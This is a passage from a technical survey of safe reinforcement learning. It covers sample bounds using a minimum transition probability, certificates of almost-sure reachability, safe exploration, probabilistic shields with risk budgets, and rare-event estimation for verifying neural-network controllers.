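Suppose every possible transition has probability at least p_min = 0.01, and the tester accepts an error probability of δ = 0.05. If a transition doesn't appear in 299 independent trials of the same action in the same state, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that it doesn't exist, because no probability between 0 and 0.01 is allowed. Without p_min, the same trials would show only that the transition is rare, at the same confidence.

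Learning every support takes more trials, because every transition must be observed. In a model with 1,000 state-action pairs, each pair can have at most 100 outcomes if p_min = 0.01, so there are at most 100,000 transitions. Dividing δ among them raises the requirement to 1,444 trials per pair. Deterministic models are the special case p_min = 1, where one trial per pair is enough.

The conclusion depends on the assumed bound being correct. If an exit has a true probability of 0.001 and the designer sets p_min to 0.01, there is a 74% chance that the exit never occurs in 299 trials and the tester wrongly rules it out.

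Knowing the support in advance is enough to determine whether a policy can succeed almost surely, but it doesn't restore the full guarantee. Suppose one action leaves g for h with probability 0.9p and for q with probability 0.1p, while the other has these probabilities swapped. Both actions have the same support, so the agent has to observe exits from g to find out which is better, and exits become arbitrarily rare as p approaches zero.

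Perez and colleagues instead assume a known limit on how long a run takes to show its long-term behaviour. Their recurrence time T is the number of steps after which, with high probability, a run has entered a set of states it will never leave and visited each of them twice. Their algorithm treats any action it has tried too few times as certain to succeed, which encourages the agent to try it. The number of samples the algorithm needs is polynomial in T and the size of the model.

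p_min also gives a bound on T, but it may be extremely loose. In one experiment by Perez and colleagues, an agent must keep returning to two cells of a small grid while avoiding a trap. With a tolerance of 5%, T is 19, but the bound calculated from the smallest transition probability, 0.2, is about 22 billion steps. Even with T = 19, the theory requires about 71 million samples of each action in each state. They found an optimal policy every time with that setting, and in a second experiment far fewer samples were usually enough.

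Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2025), in *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications*, use p_min to learn the supports first. The supports determine which end components satisfy the formula, so the remaining task is to reach one that does while avoiding those that don't. Their regret is the gap between the best possible probability of success and that of the policy in use, summed over all training episodes. Ignoring logarithmic factors, regret over K episodes grows no faster than √K, so the average gap shrinks towards zero. In a grid experiment, their algorithm converged in fewer episodes than that of Perez and colleagues.

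Designers who know none of these quantities can accept a weaker result. Yang and colleagues describe an earlier algorithm that runs for a set time and reports a bound on how far its policy can be from optimal. In the worst case the bound is 1, which gives no information about the policy.

### Guessing p_min in stages

Palasamudram and colleagues avoid assuming a value for p_min by guessing smaller and smaller ones. Their algorithm learns to reach a target and works in stages k = 1, 2, 3 and so on:

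1. Set the guess for p_min, the permitted error probability and the tolerance all to 1/2ᵏ.
2. Simulate a number of runs that depends on k, mostly following the previous stage's policy but sometimes acting at random.
3. Use the guess to decide when the agent is stuck. If it has tried every action in a possible end component often enough without leaving, treat the component as closed.
4. Compute lower and upper bounds on the probability of reaching the target, output the best policy, and go on to the next stage.

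Early stages may be wrong because their guess for p_min, which is 1/2ᵏ at stage k, is too high. Once the guess falls below the true p_min, stage k produces a policy within its tolerance of optimal with probability at least 1 − 1/2ᵏ. A finite MDP has finitely many memoryless deterministic policies, so there is a positive gap in value between the best and the next best. Once the tolerance falls below that gap, any policy within the tolerance must be optimal. The failure probabilities have a finite sum, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma, with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail and every policy produced from some stage onwards is optimal.

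The agent never learns which stage that is, because it depends on p_min and on the gap between policies, so the current policy has no guarantee whenever the designer stops the algorithm. For ten states, two actions and probabilities in whole percentages, the proven lower bound on the gap is about 10⁻⁹⁸, and the tolerance doesn't get that small until stage 326. The number of runs per stage also grows quickly. If the agent acts at random 10% of the time in such a model, the proof allows for a transition that appears in only one run in 10⁴³ at stage 10.

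A modified version of the algorithm did much better in practice when Palasamudram and colleagues tested it on nine standard benchmarks. The policies stopped improving at a median of stage 2, when the guess for p_min was still 1/4. But in the Dining Philosophers benchmark, the lower and upper bounds began to converge only around stage 16, so the algorithm had found an optimal policy long before it had evidence that the policy was optimal.

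### Certifying a policy from samples

*Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (Akshay, Bansal and Mahla, 2026) studies whether samples can prove that a fixed policy reaches a target with probability 1. The certificate is a ranking supermartingale, which gives every state a non-negative rank. From any state outside the target, the expected rank must fall by at least a fixed positive amount at the next step. Ranks can't fall below zero, so the run eventually reaches the target with probability 1.

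Suppose the ledge leads to Goal with probability 0.4 and the agent otherwise slips back to Start. If Start has rank 2.5 and Goal has rank 0, the expected rank after one attempt is 0.6 × 2.5 = 1.5, a decrease of 1. In a finite MDP, such ranks exist exactly when the policy reaches the target almost surely from every state.

Akshay and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed to check a proposed certificate cannot be bounded using only the model's size and δ. In their example, a state leads to the target with probability ε and otherwise loops back to itself. The policy succeeds for every ε above 0 and fails at ε = 0. This is the pump problem with success in place of failure.

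The paper claims the same for producing a certificate, but its proof wrongly assumes that a learner can't output correct ranks before it observes the rare transition. In the paper's three-state example, the ranks 2, 1 and 0 are correct for every ε above 0, so a learner could guess them. A different example repairs the result. Suppose states x and y each usually lead back to themselves. In one environment, x occasionally leads to y and y to the target. In the other, y occasionally leads to x and x to the target. A valid certificate must rank x above y in the first environment and y above x in the second, and the learner can't tell which environment it is in until it observes a rare transition.

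When p_min is known, Akshay and colleagues estimate the transition probabilities and use the expected number of steps to the target as each state's rank. If B is the largest rank and η is the total error in the estimated probabilities, the ranks are also valid for the true environment whenever Bη < 1. The number of samples required can be enormous. It is polynomial in D(2/p_min)ᴰ, where D is the largest number of steps on a shortest path to the target. For p_min = 0.01 and D = 10, that expression is about 10²⁴.

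The condition Bη < 1 was tested on seven small models by changing the probabilities slightly and checking whether the old ranks still worked. The ranks worked in all seven, but the condition held in only four. In a 100-state model, one rare transition raised B to about 10,667, so Bη was about 107 even though η was only 0.01. These tests measure how well certificates survive small errors, not how many samples it takes to learn a certificate.

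Akshay and colleagues leave open whether exponentially many samples are necessary. They aren't if the tester can sample from any state. In a finite model with a known set of states, the tester only has to observe one path from each state to the target. Unobserved transitions don't matter, because each leads to another state that also has a path. With p_min = 0.01 and 100 states, 757 samples in each state are enough to find all these paths with 95% probability. The tester can then compute valid ranks, which may be exponentially large, from only the length of each path and p_min.

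Data can therefore confirm that a policy reaches a target almost surely from every state. Once the tester has observed a path to the target from each state, this conclusion has no probability of error. A single observed exit likewise proves that a set is unsafe, but no number of trials without an exit can prove that it is safe unless the tester knows p_min, a lower bound on the nonzero transition probabilities.

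### Exploring without accidents

An agent that learns in the real world has to establish safety while it collects data. *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues, 2019) shows how much easier this is when every action has one outcome. A state is defined there as safe if the agent knows how to get from it back to an initial safe set. The agent doesn't know the transition function T in advance, but trying an action once in a state shows what it will always do there.

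The agent learns about states it hasn't visited by using limits on how much outcomes can differ between similar states and actions. Suppose positions up to 2 are safe, and a jump to the left from 2 ended at 1.6. If outcomes differ by at most 1.4 times the difference in starting positions, the same jump from 2.2 must end within 0.28 of 1.6, between 1.32 and 1.88. That range is inside the safe set, so 2.2 is safe too. Each new observation narrows the possible outcomes elsewhere, and the safe set grows.

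Bıyık and colleagues tested this on two simulated robots that move along a line, one over mud and one over hills. Random exploration soon got the robot stuck in the mud, but the safe methods did not. Choosing the actions that most reduced uncertainty worked better than choosing those expected to immediately enlarge the safe set the most. The second rule left the hill robot near one edge of its range. No method found the whole safe region of the hills within 600 actions. The approach also needs much more computation as dimensions are added, because the number of states on the boundary of the safe set grows exponentially.

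When transitions are stochastic, one visit without an accident proves little about safety. Repeating the test doesn't solve the problem, because the agent detects the risk only by having an accident. If the risk is 1% per trial, 299 trials have a 95% chance of revealing it, and therefore the same chance of causing at least one accident. The agent has to get its evidence from another source.

Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2021), in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, let the agent practise on something similar. Their example is a tightrope walker who trains on a rope a few feet off the ground. The designer supplies analogies that match each outcome on the practice rope with one on the real rope, a limit on the total difference between the two sets of probabilities, and the minimum nonzero transition probability, τ. For analogies that extend the safe set, the difference must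 be at most τ/4. If an outcome never happens on the practice rope, its probability on the real one is then at most τ/4, and since every nonzero probability is at least τ, it must be zero.

The algorithm Analogous Safe-state Exploration (ASE) plans the most promising route to its goal under optimistic assumptions. If it can't yet show that the whole route is safe, it tries actions that would help determine whether it is. It follows the route only once every state the route may lead to is in the safe set.

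| | Bıyık and colleagues | Roderick and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown transitions | Deterministic | Stochastic |
| Initial safe set | Known routes between all its states | Every state reachable from every other without leaving the set |
| Evidence about untried actions | Limits on how quickly outcomes change | Analogies with tried actions |
| Minimum probability | Not needed | Known |
| Safety guarantee | Certain | Probability at least 1 − δ for the whole run |
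| Aim | Enlarge the safe set | Find a near-optimal safe policy |

ASE's guarantee covers an unlimited run, including training. Roderick and colleagues contrast this with allowing a small risk at every step, which would eventually make an accident almost certain. The guarantee also assumes that the agent knows which actions are immediately dangerous, can travel between safe states in reasonable time, and has a close enough analogy for every action on a return path. The last assumption is very demanding, because someone has to know that the two situations are alike before the agent has tried the dangerous one.

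In experiments on a grid of islands and a simple platform game, ASE and the other safe methods never reached a dangerous state. Three methods without safety checks averaged between 85 and 5,016 dangerous states in the grid and between 83 and 768 in the game. ASE also made far fewer poor choices than the other safe methods because it explored only what mattered for its route.

More recent work keeps the idea of a growing safe set. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) requires a state to be safe in itself, to have a guaranteed way back, and to be reachable without passing through states that fail either test. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) has the agent estimate a safety value for each state and restricts it to states whose pessimistic estimate is high enough. It proves that the agent stays safe at all times with probability at least 1 − δ, and that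 the exploration phase ends after a bounded number of steps. In a grid experiment, its safe set grew faster than that of an earlier method, with much less computation. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) takes the more practical approach of first training a separate safety policy, then keeping it fixed while the agent learns to reach a range of goals.

### Returning with high probability

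Guaranteed return is often too strict a requirement. A helicopter always has some chance of crashing, so an agent that required certainty of returning would never take off. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) therefore require only that an agent recalled at a random time can return home with at least a chosen probability. Their agent starts with a belief about which transition functions are likely, and its beliefs about different places are linked, so it can learn about a slope before driving onto it.

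The return policy has to work across the environments the agent considers possible. Suppose two environments are equally likely, the way home is through the upper door in one and the lower door in the other, and choosing the wrong door is fatal. A way home exists in both, but the agent doesn't know which door to use, so it is unsafe to go where it would have to choose.

Once some risk is acceptable, a fixed list of safe states and actions is no longer enough. An agent will probably survive crossing the ledge twice, but will almost surely fall if it keeps crossing forever. The state and action are the same in both cases, so whether the action is safe depends on the rest of the policy. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any sufficiently safe policy exists is NP-hard in their setting. They instead impose a stricter condition that is efficient to check, which keeps the safety guarantee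 but may rule out some safe exploration. With this method, agents explored simulated grids of up to 50 by 100 cells.

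## Whether a runtime filter can enforce a risk limit

Once a designer accepts some risk, the safety of an action depends on the rest of the policy, but a runtime filter receives only the history of the current run and the agent's next choice. Those inputs are enough for a classical shield to guarantee that the agent never reaches a bad state, without ever blocking a policy that carries no risk.

A designer with a safety threshold ν above 0 would like a shield that keeps the agent's probability of reaching a bad state at or below ν and leaves unchanged any policy that already meets this limit. Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can do both in every MDP.

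### Judging one action at a time

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, proposed the δ-shield, which compares each action with the safest one available. Let r(a) be the lowest risk of failure that any policy can achieve after taking action a, and let r* be the smallest of these values in the current state. The shield allows a if

δ · r(a) ≤ r*.

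Here δ is a setting between 0 and 1, unrelated to the error probability of a learning algorithm. At δ = 1 the shield allows only the safest actions, and at δ = 0.5 it allows actions up to twice as risky as the safest one. If the safest action carries no risk, any δ above 0 blocks every risky action, and the δ-shield is the same as a classical shield. Heck and colleagues therefore also tested an additive version, which allows any action whose risk exceeds that of the safest one by no more than a fixed margin.

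In the earlier example of the robot that makes three trips with ν = 0.1, the additive shield allows the ledge on every trip if the margin is 0.05 or more, and the total risk is 0.143, which exceeds the limit. With a smaller margin, the shield never allows the ledge, although two crossings would be within the limit. No margin makes it allow exactly two crossings, because it doesn't count earlier ones.

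The value r(a) is the risk if the agent behaves as safely as possible afterwards, but it may not. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a sequence of bad choices may lead to failure with high probability. They discuss a stricter shield that assumes the worst possible choices after each action and applies a fixed limit, but this shield could leave the agent in a state with no permitted action.

The multiplicative rule can even allow a single action that breaks the limit. If ν = 0.1, δ = 0.5 and the safest action has a risk of 0.1, an action with a risk of 0.2 is allowed.

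δ-shields can still prevent many failures. In a small Pac-Man maze with one ghost, Jansen and colleagues' shield raised the share of games won during training from 4% to 84%. With three ghosts in a larger maze, the share rose only from 1% to 7%. The shield looked ten steps ahead, which was too short to keep the player from being surrounded. Some later shields also ignore past risk. The one in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* does so because this makes it easier to compute.

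### The impossibility theorem

Heck and colleagues' proof uses an MDP with five states. From the initial state s₀, a fair coin toss leads to s₁ or s₂. In either state, the agent can take a safe action, which leads to Good, or a fatal action, which leads to Bad. With a risk threshold of ν = 0.5, a policy that takes the fatal action in only one of the two states is acceptable, because its risk is 0.5, but a policy that takes it in both always ends in Bad.

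Suppose some shield had both guarantees.

1. The coin leads to s₁, and the agent proposes the fatal action. It may be following the policy that is fatal only in s₁. That policy is acceptable, so the shield must let the action through.
2. The coin leads to s₂, and the agent proposes the fatal action there. By the same argument, the shield must let it through.
3. Now the agent follows the policy that is fatal in both states. Whichever way the coin lands, the shield receives the same history and the same proposal as in step 1 or step 2, so it lets the action through. The risk is 1, which breaks the safety guarantee.

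A similar MDP exists for every ν strictly between 0 and 1. For ν = 0.1, s₀ can lead to s₁ and s₂ with probability 0.1 each and otherwise directly to Good. The risk then equals the limit if the policy takes a fatal action in one of s₁ and s₂, and exceeds it if the policy does so in both.

More memory or computing power would not help the shield, because it has no information about what the agent would have done if the coin had landed the other way. This information is irrelevant when ν = 0, because a fatal action in one branch is enough to break the limit. It is also irrelevant when the transitions and the policy are both deterministic, because there is only one branch. But the same problem arises in a deterministic environment if the agent tosses a coin to choose between s₁ and s₂.

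### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

A shield can make an assumption about how the agent would have acted in the branches that did not occur. Heck and colleagues define an optimistic shield, which assumes the agent would have acted as safely as possible, and a pessimistic one, which assumes it would have acted as dangerously as possible.

The optimistic shield keeps a running total called the incurred risk. Each choice adds

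Pr(run so far) × (lowest achievable risk after the choice − lowest achievable risk before it).

The shield allows a choice if the total, including that choice, is at most ν minus the lowest achievable risk from the initial state. Otherwise the agent must take one of the safest actions. The pessimistic shield adds up how much each choice has reduced the highest possible risk. It allows a risky choice only if this total is at least the highest possible risk from the initial state minus ν.

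For the robot with three trips, the first crossing adds 0.05 to the incurred risk and the second adds 0.95 × 0.05, for a total of 0.0975. A third would bring the total to 0.143, so the optimistic shield permits two crossings and then requires the detour. The pessimistic shield requires the detour first, because the highest possible risk is 0.143 and the robot must reduce it by at least 0.043 before crossing. One detour reduces it by 0.045, after which the robot may cross twice.

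Both shields keep the risk at 0.0975 here because a fall ends the run, so the robot never has choices left in more than one branch. In the coin example, the agent still has a choice in both s₁ and s₂. A fatal action in either state adds 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 to the incurred risk, which is just within the limit. The optimistic shield allows both actions, and the agent always ends in Bad. The pessimistic shield blocks both, although one would be acceptable.

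| Shield | Safety | Interference |
|---|---|---|
| δ-shield | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| Optimistic | On each run, the choices match those of some safe policy, but total risk may exceed ν | Never blocks a safe policy |
| Pessimistic | Total risk is at most ν | Blocks a choice only if the policy might still turn out to be unsafe |
| Saturated | Total risk is at most ν | Cannot allow any further policy without becoming unsafe |

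### Saturated shields

A saturated shield fixes in advance which branches may use the permitted risk. In the coin example, one saturated shield allows the fatal action only in s₁ and another allows it only in s₂. Infinitely many others lie in between, allowing it with probability up to p in s₁ and up to 1 − p in s₂. None of these is the most permissive, because each allows some policies that the others block.

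Heck and colleagues prove that every MDP has a saturated shield, but their general proof relies on the axiom of choice and doesn't provide an algorithm. They instead build an approximation from records of an agent's behaviour:

1. Start with a shield that allows only the safest actions.
2. Take one recorded history and the choice that the agent proposed there.
3. Compute the highest risk of any policy that the shield would allow if it also permitted this choice.
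4. Add the choice if that risk is at most ν, and leave it out otherwise. Return to step 2.

Every shield in the sequence is safe, and the sequence approaches a saturated shield. The result depends on the order of the records. If the fatal action in s₁ comes first, the shield will never allow the fatal action in s₂, even if that action earns far more reward.

The same procedure can run while the agent is operating, but the shield may change only between episodes. Suppose a program updated it at every step. If the coin led to s₁, adding the fatal action there would still leave the shield safe, so the program would allow it immediately. The same would happen at s₂. The agent would always end in Bad, although each shield was safe. Fixing the shield before the toss prevents this, because the permission can't then depend on how the coin lands.

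### What happened in the experiments

Heck and colleagues tested their shields in four environments: the corridor (15 states), power management (797 states) and two drone environments (1,859 and about 87,000 states). They used greedy, timid and random agents and three thresholds for each environment. Each environment has a policy with no risk, so the multiplicative δ-shield blocked the same choices as the classical shield. The pessimistic shield was about as restrictive.

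The table shows selected results. Each pair gives the agent's risk and the share of its choices that the shield allowed. The online shield grows during operation, and the offline shield comes from a million recorded steps.

| Environment and agent | ν | Risk without shield | Classical | Additive δ-shield | Online | Offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, greedy | 0.1 | 0.125 | 0 / 2% | 0 / 2% | 0.100 / 20% | 0.100 / 20% |
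| Power management, greedy | 0.01 | 0.479 | 0 / 77% | 0.479 / about 100% | 0.010 / 79% | 0.010 / 79% |
| Power management, greedy | 0.2 | 0.479 | 0 / 77% | 0.479 / about 100% | 0.062 / 87% | 0.097 / 91% |
| Small drone task, greedy | 0.2 | 0.240 | 0 / 21% | 0.240 / about 100% | 0.160 / 54% | 0.200 / 66% |
| Small drone task, random | 0.2 | 0.962 | 0 / 72% | 0.052 / 84% | 0 / 72% | 0 / 72% |
| Large drone task, greedy | 0.2 | 0.912 | 0 / 16% | 0.139 / 92% | 0.197 / 73% | 0.200 / 74% |

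The additive δ-shield had no effect on the greedy agent in power management. The risk stayed at 0.479 whether the limit was 0.01, 0.05 or 0.2, because almost no single choice was risky enough to block. With this shield, the risk exceeded the limit in 12 of the 36 combinations of environment, agent and threshold. In some of the others, such as the large drone task, the risk stayed within the limit and the shield allowed more than the safe shields did, but it does not guarantee this result.

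In the corridor, the online and offline shields allowed 2% of the greedy agent's choices when the limit was 0 and about 20% when it was 0.1. With ν = 0.2, the agent is safe without any shield, so an ideal shield would have allowed all its choices. The online shield allowed 94% and the offline shield 97%.

Neither shield gained much with the random agent in the small drone task, probably because that agent seldom repeats a history and the records rarely cover its next choice. A memoryless version, which decides from the current state alone, allowed 81% of the agent's choices at a risk of 0.027. But for the greedy agent in the large drone task, it allowed only 16%, compared with 74% for the offline shield.

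The optimistic shield also fails when the agent acts randomly. In the corridor, it allowed nearly everything the random agent did, and the risk was about 73% even with ν = 0.05. The risk is spread over so many runs that each has a low probability, so the incurred risk on any one run is small.

The figures for the online and optimistic shields come from simulated episodes of 50 steps, which can miss later failures, so the claim that the online shield keeps risk within ν over a whole run rests on the proof. In power management, the optimistic shield allowed almost all of the greedy agent's choices, yet the simulated risk was about 0.165 instead of 0.479.

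These shields were practical to run. The online shield handled at least 700 decisions per second in every environment, compared with over 2,000 for the classical shield. No shield needed more than 500 megabytes of extra memory.

### Letting the agent divide the risk

An online or offline shield divides the permitted risk according to which records come first. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025), the agent chooses how to divide it instead. This method requires the transition probabilities of the part of the MDP that affects safety.

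The state includes a violation budget y, which is the probability of failure that the agent may still use. It starts at ν. At each step, the agent chooses an action a and declares a budget v(s') for every possible next state s'. The shield accepts this if

- Σ P(s' | s, a) v(s') ≤ y, so the average next budget is no higher than the current one,
- each v(s') is at least the lowest achievable risk from s', which is 1 for a bad state.

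The agent then continues with the budget it declared for the state it reaches. If it randomizes its action, the average in the first condition also covers the possible actions.

In the coin example, the agent starts with a budget of 0.5 and must declare budgets for s₁ and s₂ before the toss.

| Budgets for s₁ and s₂ | Average | What the shield permits |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | The fatal action in s₁ only |
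| (0, 1) | 0.5 | The fatal action in s₂ only |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | The fatal action with probability up to 0.5 in either state |
| (1, 1) | 1 | Nothing, because the average exceeds 0.5 |

For the robot with three trips, the budget starts at 0.1. Crossing the ledge requires a budget of 1 for Pit, so the budget v after a successful crossing must satisfy 0.05 × 1 + 0.95v ≤ 0.1, which limits v to about 0.0526. A second crossing reduces the budget to about 0.0028. The robot can then take the ledge a third time with probability at most 0.055, the same limit that the direct calculation gave for the whole task. The robot doesn't have to remember its earlier crossings separately, because the budget already accounts for them.

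### Why the budget rule is both safe and optimal

The probability of reaching a bad state within n steps is at most the current budget. The proof is by induction on n. For n = 0, a bad state has a budget of 1, and any other state has a risk of 0. Now suppose the bound holds for n steps. The risk within n + 1 steps is the average of the risks from the possible next states. Each of these risks is at most the budget declared for that state, and the average of those budgets is at most the current budget. The bound therefore holds for every n, so the risk over an unlimited run is at most the initial budget ν. The budget also never falls below the lowest achievable risk, so a safest action is always available and the agent never gets stuck.

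Optimality holds because the shield permits every policy whose total risk is at most ν, including the one with the highest return, if the agent declares the right budgets. At each step, the agent can declare the policy's own risk from each next state as that state's budget. The average of these risks is the policy's current risk, so the first condition holds. The second holds because no policy's risk is below the lowest achievable risk.

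In practice, the shield uses an upper bound on the lowest achievable risk, obtained from the two-bound version of value iteration, so the shield may be slightly too strict. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the best return under the shield approaches the best safe return as this bound tightens, if some policy has a risk strictly below ν.

This result is consistent with the impossibility theorem because the two concern different kinds of shield. Heck and colleagues' theorem covers shields that receive only a history and a choice of action. At s₁, such a shield receives the same inputs from the policy that is fatal only in s₁ as from the policy that is fatal in both states. With budgets, the agent has to declare a budget for each state before the coin toss, which provides the missing information about the other branch. The policy that is fatal only in s₁ can declare (1, 0), but the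 policy that is fatal in both has no acceptable declaration.

The guarantee against interference is also weaker than the one the theorem rules out, because the shield permits each safe policy under some declaration but not under every declaration. If an agent plans to take the fatal action only in s₁ but declares (0, 1), the shield blocks that action even though the plan was safe. Adding the shield to a finished agent that has never produced budgets means first calculating how risky its policy is in each state, which a classical shield does not require.

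An agent trained with the shield can instead learn which declarations earn the most reward. If the fatal action in s₂ is the more valuable one, the agent can learn to declare (0, 1), whereas a shield built from records might have committed to s₁.

### Budgets in practice

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues trained PPO with this shield on six tasks, the largest with over 100,000 states in its safety model, and set risk limits between 0.001 and 0.05. The agents stayed within the limit throughout training. In the four tasks that involved crossing a grid, they reached or nearly reached the highest possible reward. They learned more slowly than unshielded PPO, especially where the obvious route was too dangerous. Two popular methods that constrain average cost, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, seemed to learn the safety limits but did not maximize reward across the tasks.

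The later robust shield by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues applies the same rule to probability intervals instead of exact probabilities, so the average budget must stay within y even for the worst distribution in those intervals. If the coin leads to s₁ with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, the declaration (1, 0) has a worst-case average of 0.6 and the shield rejects it. If the agent declares 0 for s₂, it can declare at most 0.83 for s₁. The software for this shield chooses budgets with a heuristic. The optimality theorem guarantees that the shield allows a good policy, but not that training will find it.

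*ProSh* (2025) extends budgets to agents that learn without a model. Its budgets limit expected discounted cost, which gives little weight to late failures. *ProSh*'s versions of the two conditions hold only approximately.

A designer can avoid declarations by fixing a risk budget for each step. *RECREG* (2026) proves that the total risk is at most ε if the budgets for all steps add up to at most ε and a backup policy is safe enough in every initial state. For the three trips, budgets of 0.05, 0.05 and 0 would permit two crossings. In an unlimited run, the budgets have to shrink towards zero, for example by halving at each step, so the agent can take almost no risk later. A budget that depends only on the step number is the same in s₁ and s₂, so the designer can't reserve the whole allowance for the branch where the risk is worth taking.

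## Whether failure probabilities can be computed at realistic scale

A shield that enforces a risk limit needs the probability of failure from each state. The shields described so far got these probabilities from finite models with up to about 100,000 states. The probability is harder to compute for a drone with a neural-network controller, because the drone has infinitely many states, may run for millions of steps and, if well designed, almost never crashes.

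### Small risks over long runs

Suppose a system fails with probability one in a million at each step, independently of earlier steps. Over a million steps, it fails with probability 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 63%. A controller that acts ten times a second takes a million steps in about 28 hours. To keep the total risk over that time below 1%, the risk per step has to be below about one in a hundred million. Small errors in the calculation also add up, so if each step adds an error of 10⁻⁷, the total may be wrong by 0.1 after a million steps.

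One solution is to show that the risk stops accumulating. Wu and colleagues do this for systems with bounded noise of unknown distribution. They look for an invariant set, which the system never leaves once it enters. They use samples of the noise to show that, at each step, a system outside this set makes a certain amount of progress towards it with probability at least 1 − ε. If K such steps are enough to reach the set, the probability of staying safe forever is at least (1 − ε)ᴷ. With ε = 0.001 and K = 50, this is about 95%. The guarantee holds only with a certain confidence, because the samples may be unrepresentative. With unbounded noise, there is usually no invariant set to reach.

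### Testing for rare failures

To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below one in a million, a tester needs about three million independent trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the number of trials needed rises to about 4.7 million. Good systems often fail this test, since one whose true failure rate is half the limit has a 78% chance of at least one failure in three million trials.

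The trials have to be separate runs, because consecutive steps of one run share the same weather and worn parts. Their results apply only to the policy tested, so retraining the agent requires new trials.

Some methods for verifying neural controllers are tests of this kind. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) describes schemes that treat the controller as a black box and simulate runs. For the same limit and confidence level, these schemes also need about three million runs without a violation.

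Measuring a failure rate takes even more trials than showing that it is low. Estimating a probability p to within 10% of its value, at 95% confidence, takes about 384/p trials, or 384 million when p is one in a million.

### Making failures more common in simulation

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed to estimate the failure probability by simulating a different distribution, called the proposal, in which failures are common. The tester then weights each failing run by its true probability divided by its probability under the proposal, counts every other run as zero, and averages over all runs.

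Suppose a machine fails only if three independent faults occur together, each with probability 0.01. The true failure probability is 10⁻⁶. If the tester raises each fault's probability to 0.5, one run in eight fails, and each failing run has a weight of (0.01/0.5)³ = 8 × 10⁻⁶. Counting the other runs as zero, the average over all runs is 1/8 × 8 × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁶, which equals the true probability. About 2,700 runs now give the accuracy that took 384 million with the original fault probabilities.

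The accuracy of the estimate depends on the proposal. Suppose the machine also has a cable that breaks with probability 9 × 10⁻⁶, and the tester leaves this probability unchanged in the proposal. The true failure probability is now about 10⁻⁵, but there is a 98% chance that the cable never breaks in 2,700 runs. The tester would then report about 10⁻⁶, a tenth of the true value, with a narrow confidence interval. The ideal proposal would generate only failing runs, in their true proportions, but the tester would already have to know how the system fails to construct it.

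Splitting is an alternative that does not change the probabilities. The simulator saves runs that get closer to failure than usual and restarts several copies from each, with new random numbers. If failure is six levels away and a run at each level reaches the next with probability 0.1, the tester can estimate six probabilities of 0.1 instead of one of 10⁻⁶. The tester has to choose a good measure of closeness to failure.

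*ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Abate, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes results from the stochastic-models category of ARCH-COMP, an annual friendly competition for verification tools. In one example, two self-driving cars move into the same gap between lanes. Splitting gave a collision probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁷ in the safest version, where ordinary simulation found no collisions. In a riskier version, the two methods roughly agreed, at 8.6 × 10⁻⁵ and 7.9 × 10⁻⁵.

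Splitting helped much less on a model of a sewage plant, where the rare event becomes less likely as the buffer tank gets larger.

| Buffer (million litres) | Probability of the event | Ordinary simulation | Splitting | Numerical integration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.2 × 10⁻³ | 1 s | 1 s | 0.14 s |
| 34 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 6 s | 6 s | 0.13 s |
| 38 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 67 s | 59 s | 0.13 s |
| 42 | 9.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 865 s | 705 s | 0.11 s |

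Ordinary simulation takes about ten times longer for each tenfold drop in the failure probability. Numerical integration takes a fraction of a second at every probability tested, but only because this model has a single random variable.

### Too many states

A model checker can avoid sampling if it can list the states. Each added component multiplies the number of states, a problem known as state explosion. Ten robots that can each be in 100 places have 10²⁰ joint positions, and storing one ordinary decimal number for each would take 800 million terabytes. Programs can leave out states that the policy never reaches and details that don't affect safety, such as the coins in Pacman, but this works only if the number of remaining states is small.

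Neural-network policies are also harder to verify in continuous state spaces. Gross and Spieker could check a network by querying it in every reachable state, but a drone's position and speed can take infinitely many values, so a verifier has to prove properties of the network's output over whole regions of states.

Some theorems about finite models also fail for continuous ones. Kazemi and Soudjani (2020), in *Formal Policy Synthesis for Continuous-Space Systems via Reinforcement Learning*, give an example where a convergence guarantee for finite MDPs fails without an extra assumption. A finite MDP always has a smallest positive transition probability, p_min, but a continuous one need not. For example, a continuous MDP could describe a latch whose chance of opening halves with every failed attempt.

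### Following a set or following a distribution

When the dynamics are deterministic, a verifier can use reachability analysis. It starts with a box of initial states, computes a set that contains every state the system could be in one step later, and repeats this until the deadline. If none of these sets touches the unsafe region, every run from the box is safe.

The sets are usually larger than necessary. Suppose a network computes x − y, where x and y are both between 0 and 1. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, gives a range of −1 to 1 for the result. But if x and y are always equal, the result is always 0. Such errors carry into the next step and can grow quickly. Better tools track some of the relationships between variables.

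In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) ran four tools on 12 systems with neural-network controllers. One tool, CORA, took 33 seconds to prove that a quadrotor with 12 state variables, starting anywhere in a box of initial positions and speeds, reaches a target altitude and stays there. CORA failed on a spacecraft docking problem with only four variables because the set of states it computed grew explosively, even though simulated runs looked stable. Training a navigation controller on sets of states, instead of the usual single states, cut CORA's verification time from 412 seconds to 2.3 seconds.

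If the quadrotor is also subject to Gaussian gusts, the set of possible states is soon unbounded, and the verifier must calculate how much probability lies in each region. A Gaussian distribution stays Gaussian under a linear function, but not under a neural network, so there is generally no short formula for the distribution after a few steps.

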